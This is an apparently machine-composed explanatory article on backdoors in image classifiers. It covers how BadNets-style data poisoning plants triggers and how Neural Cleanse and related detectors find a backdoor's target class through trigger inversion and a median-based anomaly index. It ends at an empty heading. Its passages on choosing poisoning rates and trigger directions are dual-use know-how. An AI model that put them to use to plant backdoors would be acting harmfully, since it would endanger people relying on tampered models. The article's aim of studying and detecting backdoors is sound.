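# Why a backdoored class takes a smaller perturbation to reach, and how the norm gap is used to detect backdoors

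## Backdoors, triggers and how the size of a change is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour trained into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small coloured square in the corner of a picture, and the attacker's answer is one of the model's classes, called the target class. Because one small pattern works on almost any picture, it usually takes a smaller change to a picture to reach the target class than to reach the other classes, and one family of detectors uses that difference to find backdoors.

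### A classifier as a division of space

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier, a neural network, uses these numbers to compute a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. All the points with the same predicted class form a region, and together the regions fill the space. The border where two regions meet is called a decision boundary.

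Changing an image's pixels moves the point that represents it, and if that point crosses a boundary, the classifier's answer changes. Training sets these boundaries from labelled examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can influence where the boundaries lie.

### Planting a backdoor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker picks a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, labels the copies as the target class, adds them to the training set and trains the network. The network keeps the architecture the customer specified, and only the learned weights differ.

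They first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One version of the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the unaltered images. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to read the first digit as the second when the trigger was present. The first digit is the source class, whose images the attacker wants to redirect, and the second is the target class. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean data, and in some cases slightly below it. The attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model puts in the target class, was at least 99.91% for every pair.

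A second experiment used a detector of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

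A customer who tests such a model on held-out images sees normal accuracy, because none of those images carries the trigger. The attacker also need not alter much of the training data. Altering 10% of the training examples (a poisoning rate of 10%) was enough for the digits. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, cites successful attacks in some settings at rates as low as 0.005%.

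Attackers have since moved beyond the fixed patch. NIST lists triggers that blend into the whole picture, triggers that imitate natural reflections, and physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings. Some attackers edit the model's weights or architecture directly instead of altering the training data. The patch is still the best place to start because the usual measure of trigger size is based on it.

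If somebody trains a face recogniser to give one person's photographs another person's name, with no trigger involved, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) classifies that as ordinary poisoning, not a backdoor. It is harder to tell from outside whether a network that keeps getting one category wrong has a trojan or is just badly trained. According to Reese and colleagues, false alarms from this confusion were a major problem throughout TrojAI.

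### The stamping formula

*Neural Cleanse* was the first method to reconstruct a trigger from a trained model, and Wang and colleagues needed a way to write down any patch whatever. Theirs has become standard:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original image and x′ is the stamped one. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size containing the trigger's colours. The mask m is a grid with one value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which applies equally to the pixel's red, green and blue. At each pixel, a mask value of 1 replaces the original colour with the pattern's, a value of 0 keeps the original, and a value in between mixes the two, as *BEAGLE* (2023), a later study of backdoor attacks, also explains. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern there is white, with brightness 1, a mask value of 1 changes the pixel's brightness to 1 and a mask value of 0.5 changes it to 0.6.

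The patch attacks that *Neural Cleanse* was designed to detect use masks containing only zeros and ones. The defender also uses values in between so that a computer can improve a candidate mask in small steps by following the gradient, which a strict on-or-off mask would not allow.

The trigger that Wang and colleagues planted in a classifier of German traffic signs is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 32 by 32 image. The mask is 1 at the square's 16 pixels and 0 at the other 1,008. The pattern is white at those 16 pixels, and its colours elsewhere make no difference because the mask multiplies them by zero. The mask's L1 norm, which is the sum of its values, is 16. The square covers about 1.6% of the image's 1,024 pixels.

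A norm is hard to interpret without the image size. The same team used a square trigger of 24 by 24 pixels for a face recogniser whose pictures were 224 by 224. That trigger has a norm of 576 but covers only 1.1% of the picture. So it makes sense to compare the norms of different classes within one model, but not to apply a threshold of, say, 20 pixels from one model to another.

### Four ways to measure a change

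A norm boils a list of numbers down to a single size. For a list v, such as the differences between two images, four norms are common:

- L0: the number of entries that are not zero.
- L1: the sum of the absolute values.
- L2: the square root of the sum of the squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞: the largest absolute value.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general formula for the Lp norm, ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which yields L1 for p = 1 and L2 for p = 2. For colour images, its L0 is the number of pixels that change, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change.

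The choice of norm matters because one change can be smaller than another under one norm and larger under a different norm. Suppose one change brightens sixteen pixels of a 32 by 32 greyscale image by 0.5 each, and another brightens all 1,024 pixels by 0.01.

| Norm | Sixteen pixels, by 0.5 each | All 1,024 pixels, by 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 1,024 |
| L1 | 8 | 10.24 |
| L2 | 2 | 0.32 |
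| L∞ | 0.5 | 0.01 |

By L0 and L1 the patch is the smaller change. By L2 and L∞ the faint haze is smaller, and by a wide margin.

There is a further catch. *Neural Cleanse* takes the L1 norm of the mask, and the mask is not the change in the image. Rearranging the stamping formula shows how the two relate:

x′ − x = m·(Δ − x)

The change at each pixel is the mask value times the difference between the pattern's colour and the original colour, but the norm of the mask leaves out that difference. A white square of 16 pixels has a norm of 16 both on a black background, where it changes the picture a great deal, and on a nearly white one, where it changes almost nothing. For a mask of zeros and ones, the L1 norm counts the replaced pixels and doesn't measure how much their colours changed. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting manipulated images, makes the same point about the L0 norm.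 If the mask has fractional values, the L1 norm is a weighted count, so thirty-two half-replaced pixels also give 16.

The mask norm suits patches but penalises faint patterns that cover the whole picture. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than its mask value. A haze that shifts every pixel of a 32 by 32 image by 0.03 therefore needs a mask norm of at least 30.7, nearly twice that of the white square, though a person might not notice it.

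Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, use no mask. They add a pattern v directly to the image, clip the result to the valid brightness range, and measure v by its L1 norm or squared L2 norm. A faint pattern that covers the whole image can therefore count as small. Both this approach and the mask-based one look for an unusually small trigger, but they measure size differently, so their norms can't be compared with each other.

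### One image or most images

Much of the research on fooling classifiers concerns changes tailored to a single image. Carlini and Wagner start with an image and a target class, and search for the nearest image that the network puts in that class. Such adversarial examples exist even in networks that nobody has tampered with, and the changes can be tiny. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner could make the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The attacker has to repeat the search for each new image.

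A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters the model's answer on most inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require its norm to stay below a chosen limit and the perturbation to change the answer for at least a chosen share of images. They build it by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, they add the smallest change that takes that image over its boundary, then bring the total back within the limit. The resulting perturbations changed the answers of six well-known networks on 78% to 94% of the validation images, with no colour value allowed to move by more than 10 in images whose largest value is about 250 on average. At an L2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled one of these networks on 85% of images, compared with about 10% for random vectors.

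These were standard networks with no planted trigger, so finding a universal perturbation doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. But universal perturbations are a good comparison for triggers, because both have to work on many images. An attacker chooses the trigger before knowing which images will carry it, and the yellow square has to work on stop signs in any light and from any angle. The smallest change that moves a single image into another class mostly reflects how close that image is to a boundary, and nearly every image is close to some boundary, in clean and backdoored models alike. Measuring the smallest change that moves many images at once removes most of this dependence on the individual image. Xiang and colleagues note that, in a network trained on clean data, moving every image of one class into another with a common perturbation takes a much larger perturbation than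 moving a single image does. A planted trigger can therefore stand out as an unusually small common perturbation.

Despite this likeness, universal perturbations and triggers differ in their required effect and their origin. The perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues only have to change the model's answer, whereas a trigger has to produce the target class. (In practice, most of the perturbed images ended up in a handful of "dominant" classes, although the method did not target them.) An attacker trains a trigger into the model, while people discover a universal perturbation in a finished model. Someone who has only the model can't see that history. Reese and colleagues write that a patch that reliably causes misclassification could be either, and the TrojAI evaluators tried to make their test models robust to adversarial examples partly to make the two easier to distinguish.

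### What the defender has, and wants to know

The defender starts work after the model has been trained. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, give the example of a government agency that buys a model without the right to see its training set. Xiang and colleagues add the user of a phone app and the owner of an old system whose training data no longer exist. Such a defender has the trained model, including its weights, and a few clean, correctly labelled images of each class from an independent source.

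The number of example images available varies. In the first TrojAI round, NIST supplied each model with 100 example images from each of its five classes, none of them from the training set. In the August 2020 round, it supplied only 10 or 20 per class. *Neural Cleanse* instead used training images for its search, though it reports that test images worked about as well.

The defender has neither the poisoned examples, which would be the most direct evidence, nor an untampered version of the model for comparison. Accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor because, as the BadNets experiments showed, a backdoored model can classify those images as well as a clean model does. Testing possible triggers by hand is impractical because a trigger can have any shape, colour and position. Any remaining evidence is in the model's weights.

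The defender wants to know whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, which class is its target. A detector may correctly flag a backdoored model but name the wrong class, and anyone who then tries to repair the model will be working on the wrong class. Detectors that use mask size answer both questions from the same list of numbers, the smallest mask norm they can find for each class. They also need most of the classes to be untouched, so that they have normal classes to compare with. Wang and colleagues assume this, and Xiang and colleagues assume a single target class. An attacker can break these assumptions by making every class a target. In one of the digit experiments in *BadNets*, the trigger was meant to make the network label every digit as the next one up, and the network did so for more than 99% of the stamped images.

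## Theory: why a planted trigger brings the target class closer

Comparing classes by the size of their smallest universal perturbation can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor makes its target class easier to reach. The usual reason for expecting this comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al.), which describes a trigger as a shortcut from the other classes' regions into the target's. Part of this argument is true almost by definition, but the rest is an assumption about trained networks, and later proofs cover much simpler models.

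### The shortcut argument

Wang and colleagues start with a toy problem in which every input is a point on a line. Class A occupies the left end, class B the middle and class C the right end. To make a clean model label every point as A, we have to push the points left far enough to carry the farthest point of C across all of B's region.

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with A as the target class. The trigger acts like a second dimension, at right angles to the line. Clean inputs have a low value in this dimension, and inputs carrying the trigger have a high one. The backdoored model classifies any point with a high trigger value as A, whatever its position along the line. A point of C can therefore reach A by a short move in the trigger dimension instead of a long move left along the line.

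Write |T| for the size of the trigger and δ(i→t) for the size of the smallest perturbation that moves all inputs of class i into the target class t. If the trigger works on class i, then

δ(i→t) ≤ |T|

A trigger that works on inputs of every class gives the same bound for all of them together, δ(all→t) ≤ |T|. Wang and colleagues then add a stronger claim, which they introduce with the word "intuitively":

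δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other class i

The sign ≪ means "is much smaller than". A detector that looks for an unusually small perturbation needs this second statement because the bound alone doesn't cover the other classes.

### Why the bound holds and the gap may not

The smallest perturbation that sends every input to class t can't be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is one of those perturbations. This bound doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks.

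The bound holds only under certain conditions. If the trigger works on 97% of images, the bound applies only to the smallest perturbation that moves 97% of images to the target class. Wang and colleagues point out that a badly trained trigger may fail on some classes, and that an attacker may deliberately limit it to certain source classes. In either case, the bound doesn't cover the remaining classes. It also requires the defender to search among changes of the same kind as the trigger. For example, a trigger that slightly warps the whole image doesn't limit the size of the smallest patch that would work, even if nobody notices the warping. Finally, the bound applies to the true minimum, but a computer search may stop at a larger perturbation.

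The stronger claim assumes that the trigger is small and that the other classes are far away. Attackers have a good reason to keep triggers small, since they want to avoid notice, but a large trigger still makes a backdoor. The distance to the other classes depends on the data and the training. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when the averages of two classes are close together, any accurate linear classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations. So an unattacked class can be close to another simply because the two look alike.

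Having one close neighbour isn't enough to make an unattacked class look backdoored to a detector that tries to move all inputs at once, because the hardest source class determines how large the perturbation must be. To be flagged by mistake, the class would have to be easy to reach from every other class. Some unattacked classes are, as the later section on natural triggers describes.

### A linear example

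A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so we can work out its distances by hand. Suppose a model chooses between classes A and B with the score

s = u + w·p − 10

and answers A when the score is positive. Here u is the amount of some ordinary feature, and p is the brightness of one corner pixel, which is 0 in every clean image and 1 in the trigger. A typical image of class B has u = 0 and p = 0, so its score is −10.

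In the clean model, the corner pixel has no weight (w = 0), and the only way to get this image classified as A is to raise u by 10. Poisoning the training data gives the pixel a weight of 15. The trigger then raises the score from −10 to 5, and the model classifies the image as A. The corner pixel is 0 in clean images, so their scores and the model's accuracy on them don't change.

Each unit of change in u adds 1 to the score and each unit of change in p adds 15. The smallest L1 change that reaches the target class therefore alters only the pixel, by just over 10/15, or about 0.67. (At exactly 10/15 the score is zero.) This distance was 10 before and is now below the trigger's own size of 1. Training gave the pixel more weight than the trigger needed, so a grey pixel works as well as the white one. The arithmetic agrees with the bound, since a trigger of size 1 works only if the pixel's weight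 exceeds 10, and any weight above 10 puts the distance below 1.

Because the score is linear, a given perturbation adds the same amount to every image's score, so one fixed change can move many images into the target class. An image that starts at −12 needs a pixel change of 0.8 instead of 0.67. An image that starts at −16 doesn't reach the target class even with the full trigger.

Poisoning brings only the target class, A, closer, but we need a third class to show the resulting gap. Suppose that C is also 10 units from B along an ordinary feature, and that poisoning adds the pixel's weight to A's score only. Moving a B image into C still takes a change of 10, while moving it into A takes 0.67. Moving an A image into B takes the same change as before, because the pixel could only help by going below 0, which is impossible.

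### The same trigger in different norms

These distances follow a general rule, which uses the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, a 2021 paper on robust classifiers, gives the standard definition: the dual norm of a vector w is the largest value that |w·x| can take when x has a norm of at most 1. If w holds a classifier's weights, the dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. A perturbation of size r can change it by at most r times as much. To cross the boundary it has to make up the margin, which is the distance of the score from zero. Hence

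smallest change = margin / dual norm of the weights

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this rule for linear classifiers and all Lp norms with p of at least 1. L1 and L∞ are each other's duals, so the L1 distance depends on the largest weight, and the L∞ distance depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. L2 is its own dual.

The trigger could instead cover 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.15. They are all 0 in clean images and 1 in the trigger. The total weight is still 15, so the full trigger still raises the score from −10 to 5.

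| Smallest change from B to A | Clean model | Weight 15 on one pixel | Weight 0.15 on each of 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 0.67 | 10 |
| L2 | 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| L∞ | 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The gap has disappeared in L1. The largest weight in the model is now the ordinary feature's weight of 1, so the smallest L1 perturbation is the same as before the attack. For L2, the dual norm is √(1² + 100 × 0.15²), or about 1.8, so the distance falls to roughly half its value before the attack. In L∞ every pixel can change at once, so only the total weight of 16 matters, and the distance is the same as it was with one pixel.

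The bound always holds, but it is sometimes useless. The spread-out trigger has an L1 norm of 100, so the bound guarantees only that A is at most 100 away, and A was already just 10 away before the backdoor was planted. A backdoor can therefore produce a large gap in one norm and none in another.

The result also depends on how concentrated the ordinary feature is. Pixel values in real images range from 0 to 1, so no single pixel can move by 10 units, and ordinary evidence has to come from many pixels. If the feature consisted of 100 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each, the clean L1 distance would be 100, and the spread-out trigger would shorten it to about 67. The L1 gap would return, but it would be much smaller than the one the single pixel produced. A trigger therefore shortens the L1 distance only if its heaviest pixels outweigh those of the ordinary features.

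A faint trigger that covers the whole picture is an extreme case of spreading. Guo, Li and Liu (2021) argue in *AEVA* that such a trigger must leave clean images very close to the boundary, since a tiny change to each pixel is enough to change the network's answer. They tested this on ResNet-44, an image network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they planted a watermark that covered the whole image at 10% opacity, random noise with a magnitude of 0.025 caused the network to misclassify 67.8% of clean images, compared with 1.41% for a 4 by 4 watermark and 0.2% for no backdoor. The linear rule predicts a weaker effect, because random increases and decreases mostly cancel in a weighted sum.

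### Where the trigger's weight comes from

The weight of 15 was an assumption. Statistical work on backdoors gives some idea of when training will produce a large weight and how small a trigger can be.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies triggers that shift every input by the same amount. It counts an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger along that direction succeeds however small it is. The always-dark corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used for their digits is one such direction. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction, the trigger succeeds only if its squared L2 norm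 grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. The best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least.

They illustrated this with two clouds of points, each spread more horizontally than vertically, whose centres lay 6 units apart on a horizontal line. They poisoned 20% of 100 training examples and tried triggers at several angles. The model made the fewest errors on triggered inputs when the trigger was vertical, at right angles to the line between the centres. This is very close to the extra dimension in the *Neural Cleanse* picture. It explains why |T| can be small, but not how far away the other classes are.

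A larger trigger during training doesn't always give the trigger more weight. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analyse linear classifiers whose inputs have about as many dimensions as there are training examples. For a model trained with squared error, the weight along the trigger is approximately

weight = aα / (b + cα²)

where α is the trigger's strength in the training images and a, b and c are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. The weight rises with α at first, peaks at α = √(b/c), and then falls towards zero. The reason is that a very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify even with a small weight, so training stops short of a large one.

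The distance along the trigger is the margin divided by this weight, so as the attacker strengthens the training trigger, the target class first comes closer and then moves away. Flynn and colleagues saw a matching pattern in ResNet-18, a deep network, trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. They poisoned 5% of the data with a 2 by 2 corner patch and varied its training strength, but kept its test strength fixed. The attack success rate peaked at an intermediate training strength and then declined.

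Wang, Kundu and colleagues found, by contrast, that larger triggers work better. In their analysis, the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards, so a larger trigger also pushes the test images further, whereas Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed. Both results fit the linear rule, and together they mean that the size of the gap depends on the attacker's choices during training, as well as on whether there is a backdoor.

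### Where the smallest perturbation lies

If the trigger's pixels carry the most weight, the smallest perturbation that moves inputs into the target class should change mainly those pixels. Guo and colleagues proved versions of this for two kinds of model. They drop the mask and search for an added perturbation μ that sends inputs to the target class, penalizing its L1 norm.

Their first result concerns a linear model trained with squared error on a fixed number of clean examples and a growing number of poisoned ones. As the number of poisoned examples goes to infinity, the share of μ's L1 norm that lies outside the trigger's pixels goes to zero. The proof has two steps:

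- The formula for the best-fitting weights contains a sum over the clean examples and a sum over the poisoned ones. As the poisoned examples multiply, their sum swamps the other. All poisoned examples have the same trigger and the same label, while their ordinary pixels vary around an average of zero, so the weights on the ordinary pixels shrink to nothing and only the trigger's pixels keep any weight.
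- The gradient that guides the search is always a multiple of the weights. A search that starts from zero and follows the gradient therefore moves along the weights and ends up on the trigger's pixels too.

The second step follows the plain gradient and leaves out the L1 penalty. The limit in the first step is a more serious restriction, because a linear model whose ordinary pixels have no weight can't classify clean images, and a backdoor that ruins normal accuracy is useless to the attacker. The lemma describes a tendency that grows with the amount of poison, but it doesn't give its strength at a poisoning rate of, say, 10%.

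Their second result covers kernel regression, which labels a new input by a weighted vote of the training examples, with nearby examples counting most. They chose it because extremely wide neural networks are known to behave like a form of kernel regression. With enough poisoned examples, the perturbation on the trigger's pixels converges to the difference between the trigger and the original image, so the search reconstructs the trigger. On all other pixels, the perturbation averages zero. This is weaker than the linear result, because a perturbation that brightens a pixel in some images and darkens it in others can also average zero.

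Both lemmas describe where the perturbation lies, but neither compares its size with the perturbations for other classes. Guo and colleagues write that deep networks are hard to analyze directly, and they offer the lemmas as support for an idea they then tested by experiment.

Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a 4 by 4 square as the trigger, which reached an attack success rate of 99.87%. They computed perturbations into the backdoored class and into the other classes, divided each one by its L1 norm so that its absolute values added up to 1, and recorded the highest value, or peak. A high peak means that the perturbation concentrates on a few pixels. In a sample of 1,000 perturbations, the peaks for the backdoored class reached much higher values than those for the other classes, but about 47% of the backdoored class's peaks fell within the range of the clean classes.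 Guo and colleagues attribute this overlap to images that are easy to misclassify even without a backdoor, with perturbations that look much like those a backdoor produces.

The remedy is to take the highest peak over several images. If each image independently has a 47% chance of staying in the clean range, the chance that six images all do so is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. A detector built on this idea identified both the backdoor and its target class in 91.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and correctly classified 95.4% of clean ones. On 64 by 64 images, it could no longer identify the target class once the trigger reached about 14 by 14 pixels. A larger trigger spreads the perturbation over more pixels and flattens the peak, much as spreading the weight removed the L1 gap in the linear example.

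### Does an ordinary adversarial perturbation point along the trigger?

Guo and colleagues studied perturbations aimed at the target class. Other researchers have studied perturbations meant only to make the model wrong, with no particular class in mind. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about these perturbations for linear classifiers, and *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) restates it for logistic regression, a standard linear classification method.

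The attacker adds a pattern P to ℓ training images. The model has K classes and separates the clean training images perfectly, with a margin τ. Let r be the adversarial perturbation and r_P the part of it that lies along P. If the margin is large enough and the perturbation is small enough, then

|r_P| / |r| ≥ g / √(g² + h²)

with g = (√2 − 1)·ℓ|P|² and h = ℓ|P|² + √2·K / (exp(τ) + K).

The formula guarantees a weaker similarity between the perturbation and the trigger than Niu and colleagues conclude. More poison, a larger trigger or a wider margin all raise the guaranteed overlap, but it can never exceed (√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1), which is about 0.38. A perturbation with that overlap is at an angle of 67.5 degrees to the trigger, and about 85% of its squared length lies in other directions. An overlap of 0.38 is still far above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional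 space of CIFAR-10 images typically have an overlap of about 0.02.

The experiments in the same papers went beyond what the theorem covers. On backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, more than 40% of untargeted adversarial examples landed in the target class. An even spread across the nine wrong classes would put about 11% in each, which is roughly what clean networks showed. Niu and colleagues report the same pattern for several kinds of trigger and for every choice of target class.

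Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They also applied untargeted perturbations with an L∞ limit to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, and the target class was among the classes the networks predicted least often. For a trigger that warps the image, only 1.03% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class. They describe the backdoor region as "persistent but not near for most inputs."

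The norm may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results, because an L∞ limit lets the perturbation reproduce a small patch only faintly. But Abad and colleagues also saw no preference for the target class with triggers that cover the whole image. The two groups also trained their networks differently. Abad and colleagues briefly retrained networks already trained on another image collection, and reached about 79% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 94% for Niu and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the difference in training explains the difference in results.

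The alignment result fails for at least some backdoored networks. They could still have a norm gap, because an untargeted attack moves each image across its own nearest boundary, while the norm gap depends on a single perturbation that works on most images. The target class can need the smallest such perturbation without being the nearest class to any typical image.

### From linear models to deep networks

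In a linear model, a pixel's effect on the score is the same at every brightness, but this isn't true of deep networks. If we replace the term 15p in the earlier example with one that stays at 0 until p reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply to 15 at p = 1, which standard network units can compute exactly, the trigger works as before and clean images keep their scores. But the smallest pixel change needed is now about 0.97 instead of 0.67. The bound still holds, but the gradient with respect to that pixel is zero at a clean image, so a search that follows the gradient from there gets no information about the shortcut.

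*Gotta Catch 'Em All*, a 2019 paper about planting backdoors on purpose to catch attackers, does not address this difficulty. Its proof assumes that the trigger works on nearly every input and infers that the gradient towards the triggered input becomes dominant. In the example just given, that inference is false even though the assumption is true. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks behave more like the straight line or the threshold.

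More importantly, these theorems give no lower limit on the distance to the other classes in a deep network. The stronger claim in *Neural Cleanse* requires every unattacked class to be much farther away than |T|. There is no general reason to expect this, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found small universal perturbations in ordinary networks with no backdoor.

Better evidence supports the idea that a trigger adds its own dimension. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They note that earlier work linking adversarial examples to backdoors was limited to convolutional networks. Using their knowledge of the trigger, they averaged the difference between the network's internal activations on triggered and clean images, which gave a single direction for each model.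 When they added this direction to the activations of clean images, 93.7% of the images were classified as the target class, on average over 33 models. When they removed the direction from the weights, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

So these networks seem to represent the trigger along something like a separate axis. But that axis is in the network's internal activations, and Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to find it. A defender has to look for the shortcut in the pixels, and a short step along the internal axis may require a large change to the image.

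## From the smallest trigger for each class to a verdict

A defender looking for a backdoor doesn't know which class it targets, so Wang and colleagues try every class. For each one, they search for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign clean images to that class. This is called trigger inversion. They then check whether one of the triggers is unusually small.

### Searching for a small mask

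For a candidate class t, the search looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean images:

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here x′ is an image stamped with the mask and pattern, f(x′) is the network's output for it, and |m| is the L1 norm of the mask. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to class t. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Minimizing the first term therefore favors a trigger that works, and minimizing the second favors a small one.

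The number λ sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. If λ is 0.01, removing one fully replaced pixel from the mask lowers the second term by 0.01, which reduces the total as long as the loss rises by less than that. The mask stays needlessly large if λ is too low, and shrinks until it no longer redirects the images if λ is too high.

Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger redirects more than 99% of the images. They report that detection doesn't depend much on this percentage. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the search program released with the method, works as follows for each class:

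1. Keep the network's weights fixed and start with λ at zero, so that only the loss counts.
2. Stamp batches of 32 clean images and compute how the sum would change with each value in the mask and pattern. Change those values with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each value.
3. After each round of batches, check what share of the stamped images the network puts in class t. Once that share has been at least 99% for ten rounds, set λ to a small starting value.
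4. From then on, multiply λ by 1.5 after ten successive rounds at 99% or more, and divide it by about 1.8 after ten successive rounds below 99%.
5. Keep the smallest mask so far that reached 99%. Stop when 20 rounds have failed to shrink it by more than 1% (provided that λ has gone both up and down by then), or when the rounds run out.

The mask values have to stay between 0 and 1, but gradient descent could push them outside that range. The program avoids this by writing each value as (tanh w + 1)/2 and adjusting w instead. Since tanh w always lies between −1 and 1, the mask value stays between 0 and 1 for any w.

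### Why the norm is only an upper estimate

The recorded norm is the best result of one search, so a smaller mask that works may exist. Gradient descent can stop at a mask that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different mask would be smaller. It can also miss a shortcut altogether, as in the threshold example above.

Even this upper estimate applies only to the images in the search. A mask fitted to a few images may fail on others, and one that works on most images may have to be larger. If no mask reaches 99%, the program returns the last one it tried, whose norm isn't an upper estimate. When Xiang and colleagues tested the method on ten-class models, they couldn't redirect enough images from all the other classes at once for some classes, and the search continued until the mask reached a preset size limit. These large values distorted the median, so the researchers discarded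 them.

Search errors can hide a backdoor or create a false alarm. If the search does badly on the target class, that class's norm comes out too large and the gap shrinks. If it does badly on most of the unattacked classes but well on one, that class looks suspiciously easy to reach.

### The cost of many classes

Each class needs its own search. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, each search took an average of 14.6 seconds on one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, so the whole model took 5.2 hours. A larger face recogniser with 2,622 classes could take up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per class. The searches are independent, so several processors can share them.

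Wang and colleagues shorten the search by stopping it early, since most of the shrinking happens in the first few rounds and later rounds mainly fine-tune the mask. They start the search for every class, rank the classes by norm after each round, and track the 100 with the smallest norms. In the 1,283-class model, about 80 of these 100 remained in the group from one round to the next after the first ten rounds. They stop once more than 50 have remained from one round to the next for ten rounds in a row, which took 35 minutes.

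They then run the full search on the 100 leading candidates and 100 other classes chosen at random. The random classes are needed to estimate a typical norm, because the candidates were picked for their small norms. This second part took 44 minutes, bringing the total to 1.3 hours. The target class's anomaly index was 3.92, almost the same as the 3.91 found by running the full search on every class.

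### The anomaly index

The search produces one norm per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use medians to decide, because a few extreme values barely affect them. A single extreme value would shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation, which would make that value look less extreme.

They first find the median norm and then the distance of each norm from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. For a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is therefore

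anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. Unusually large norms don't count.

The team's sample output for a backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 classes gives a median of 64.47 and a scaled MAD (already multiplied by 1.4826) of 13.24. The smallest norm is 16.12, for class 33. Its anomaly index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

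This is well above 2, so the model counts as backdoored, with class 33 as the target. The norm is also close to 16, the size of the white square that the team planted in its traffic-sign experiments. The cutoff for flagging a class is a norm of 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, and only class 33 fell below it.

The index also has a maximum, because a norm can't be negative. In this model, even a class with a norm of zero would score only 64.47/13.24, or 4.87. If the unattacked classes varied so much that the scaled MAD exceeded half the median, the maximum would fall below 2, and the rule couldn't flag any class, however small its trigger.

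Under a normal distribution, fewer than 5% of ordinary values lie far enough from the middle, in either direction, to have an index above 2. Wang and colleagues instead say that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, which does not follow. The probability that a flagged class has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are, which the norms don't measure.

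### Two or three classes

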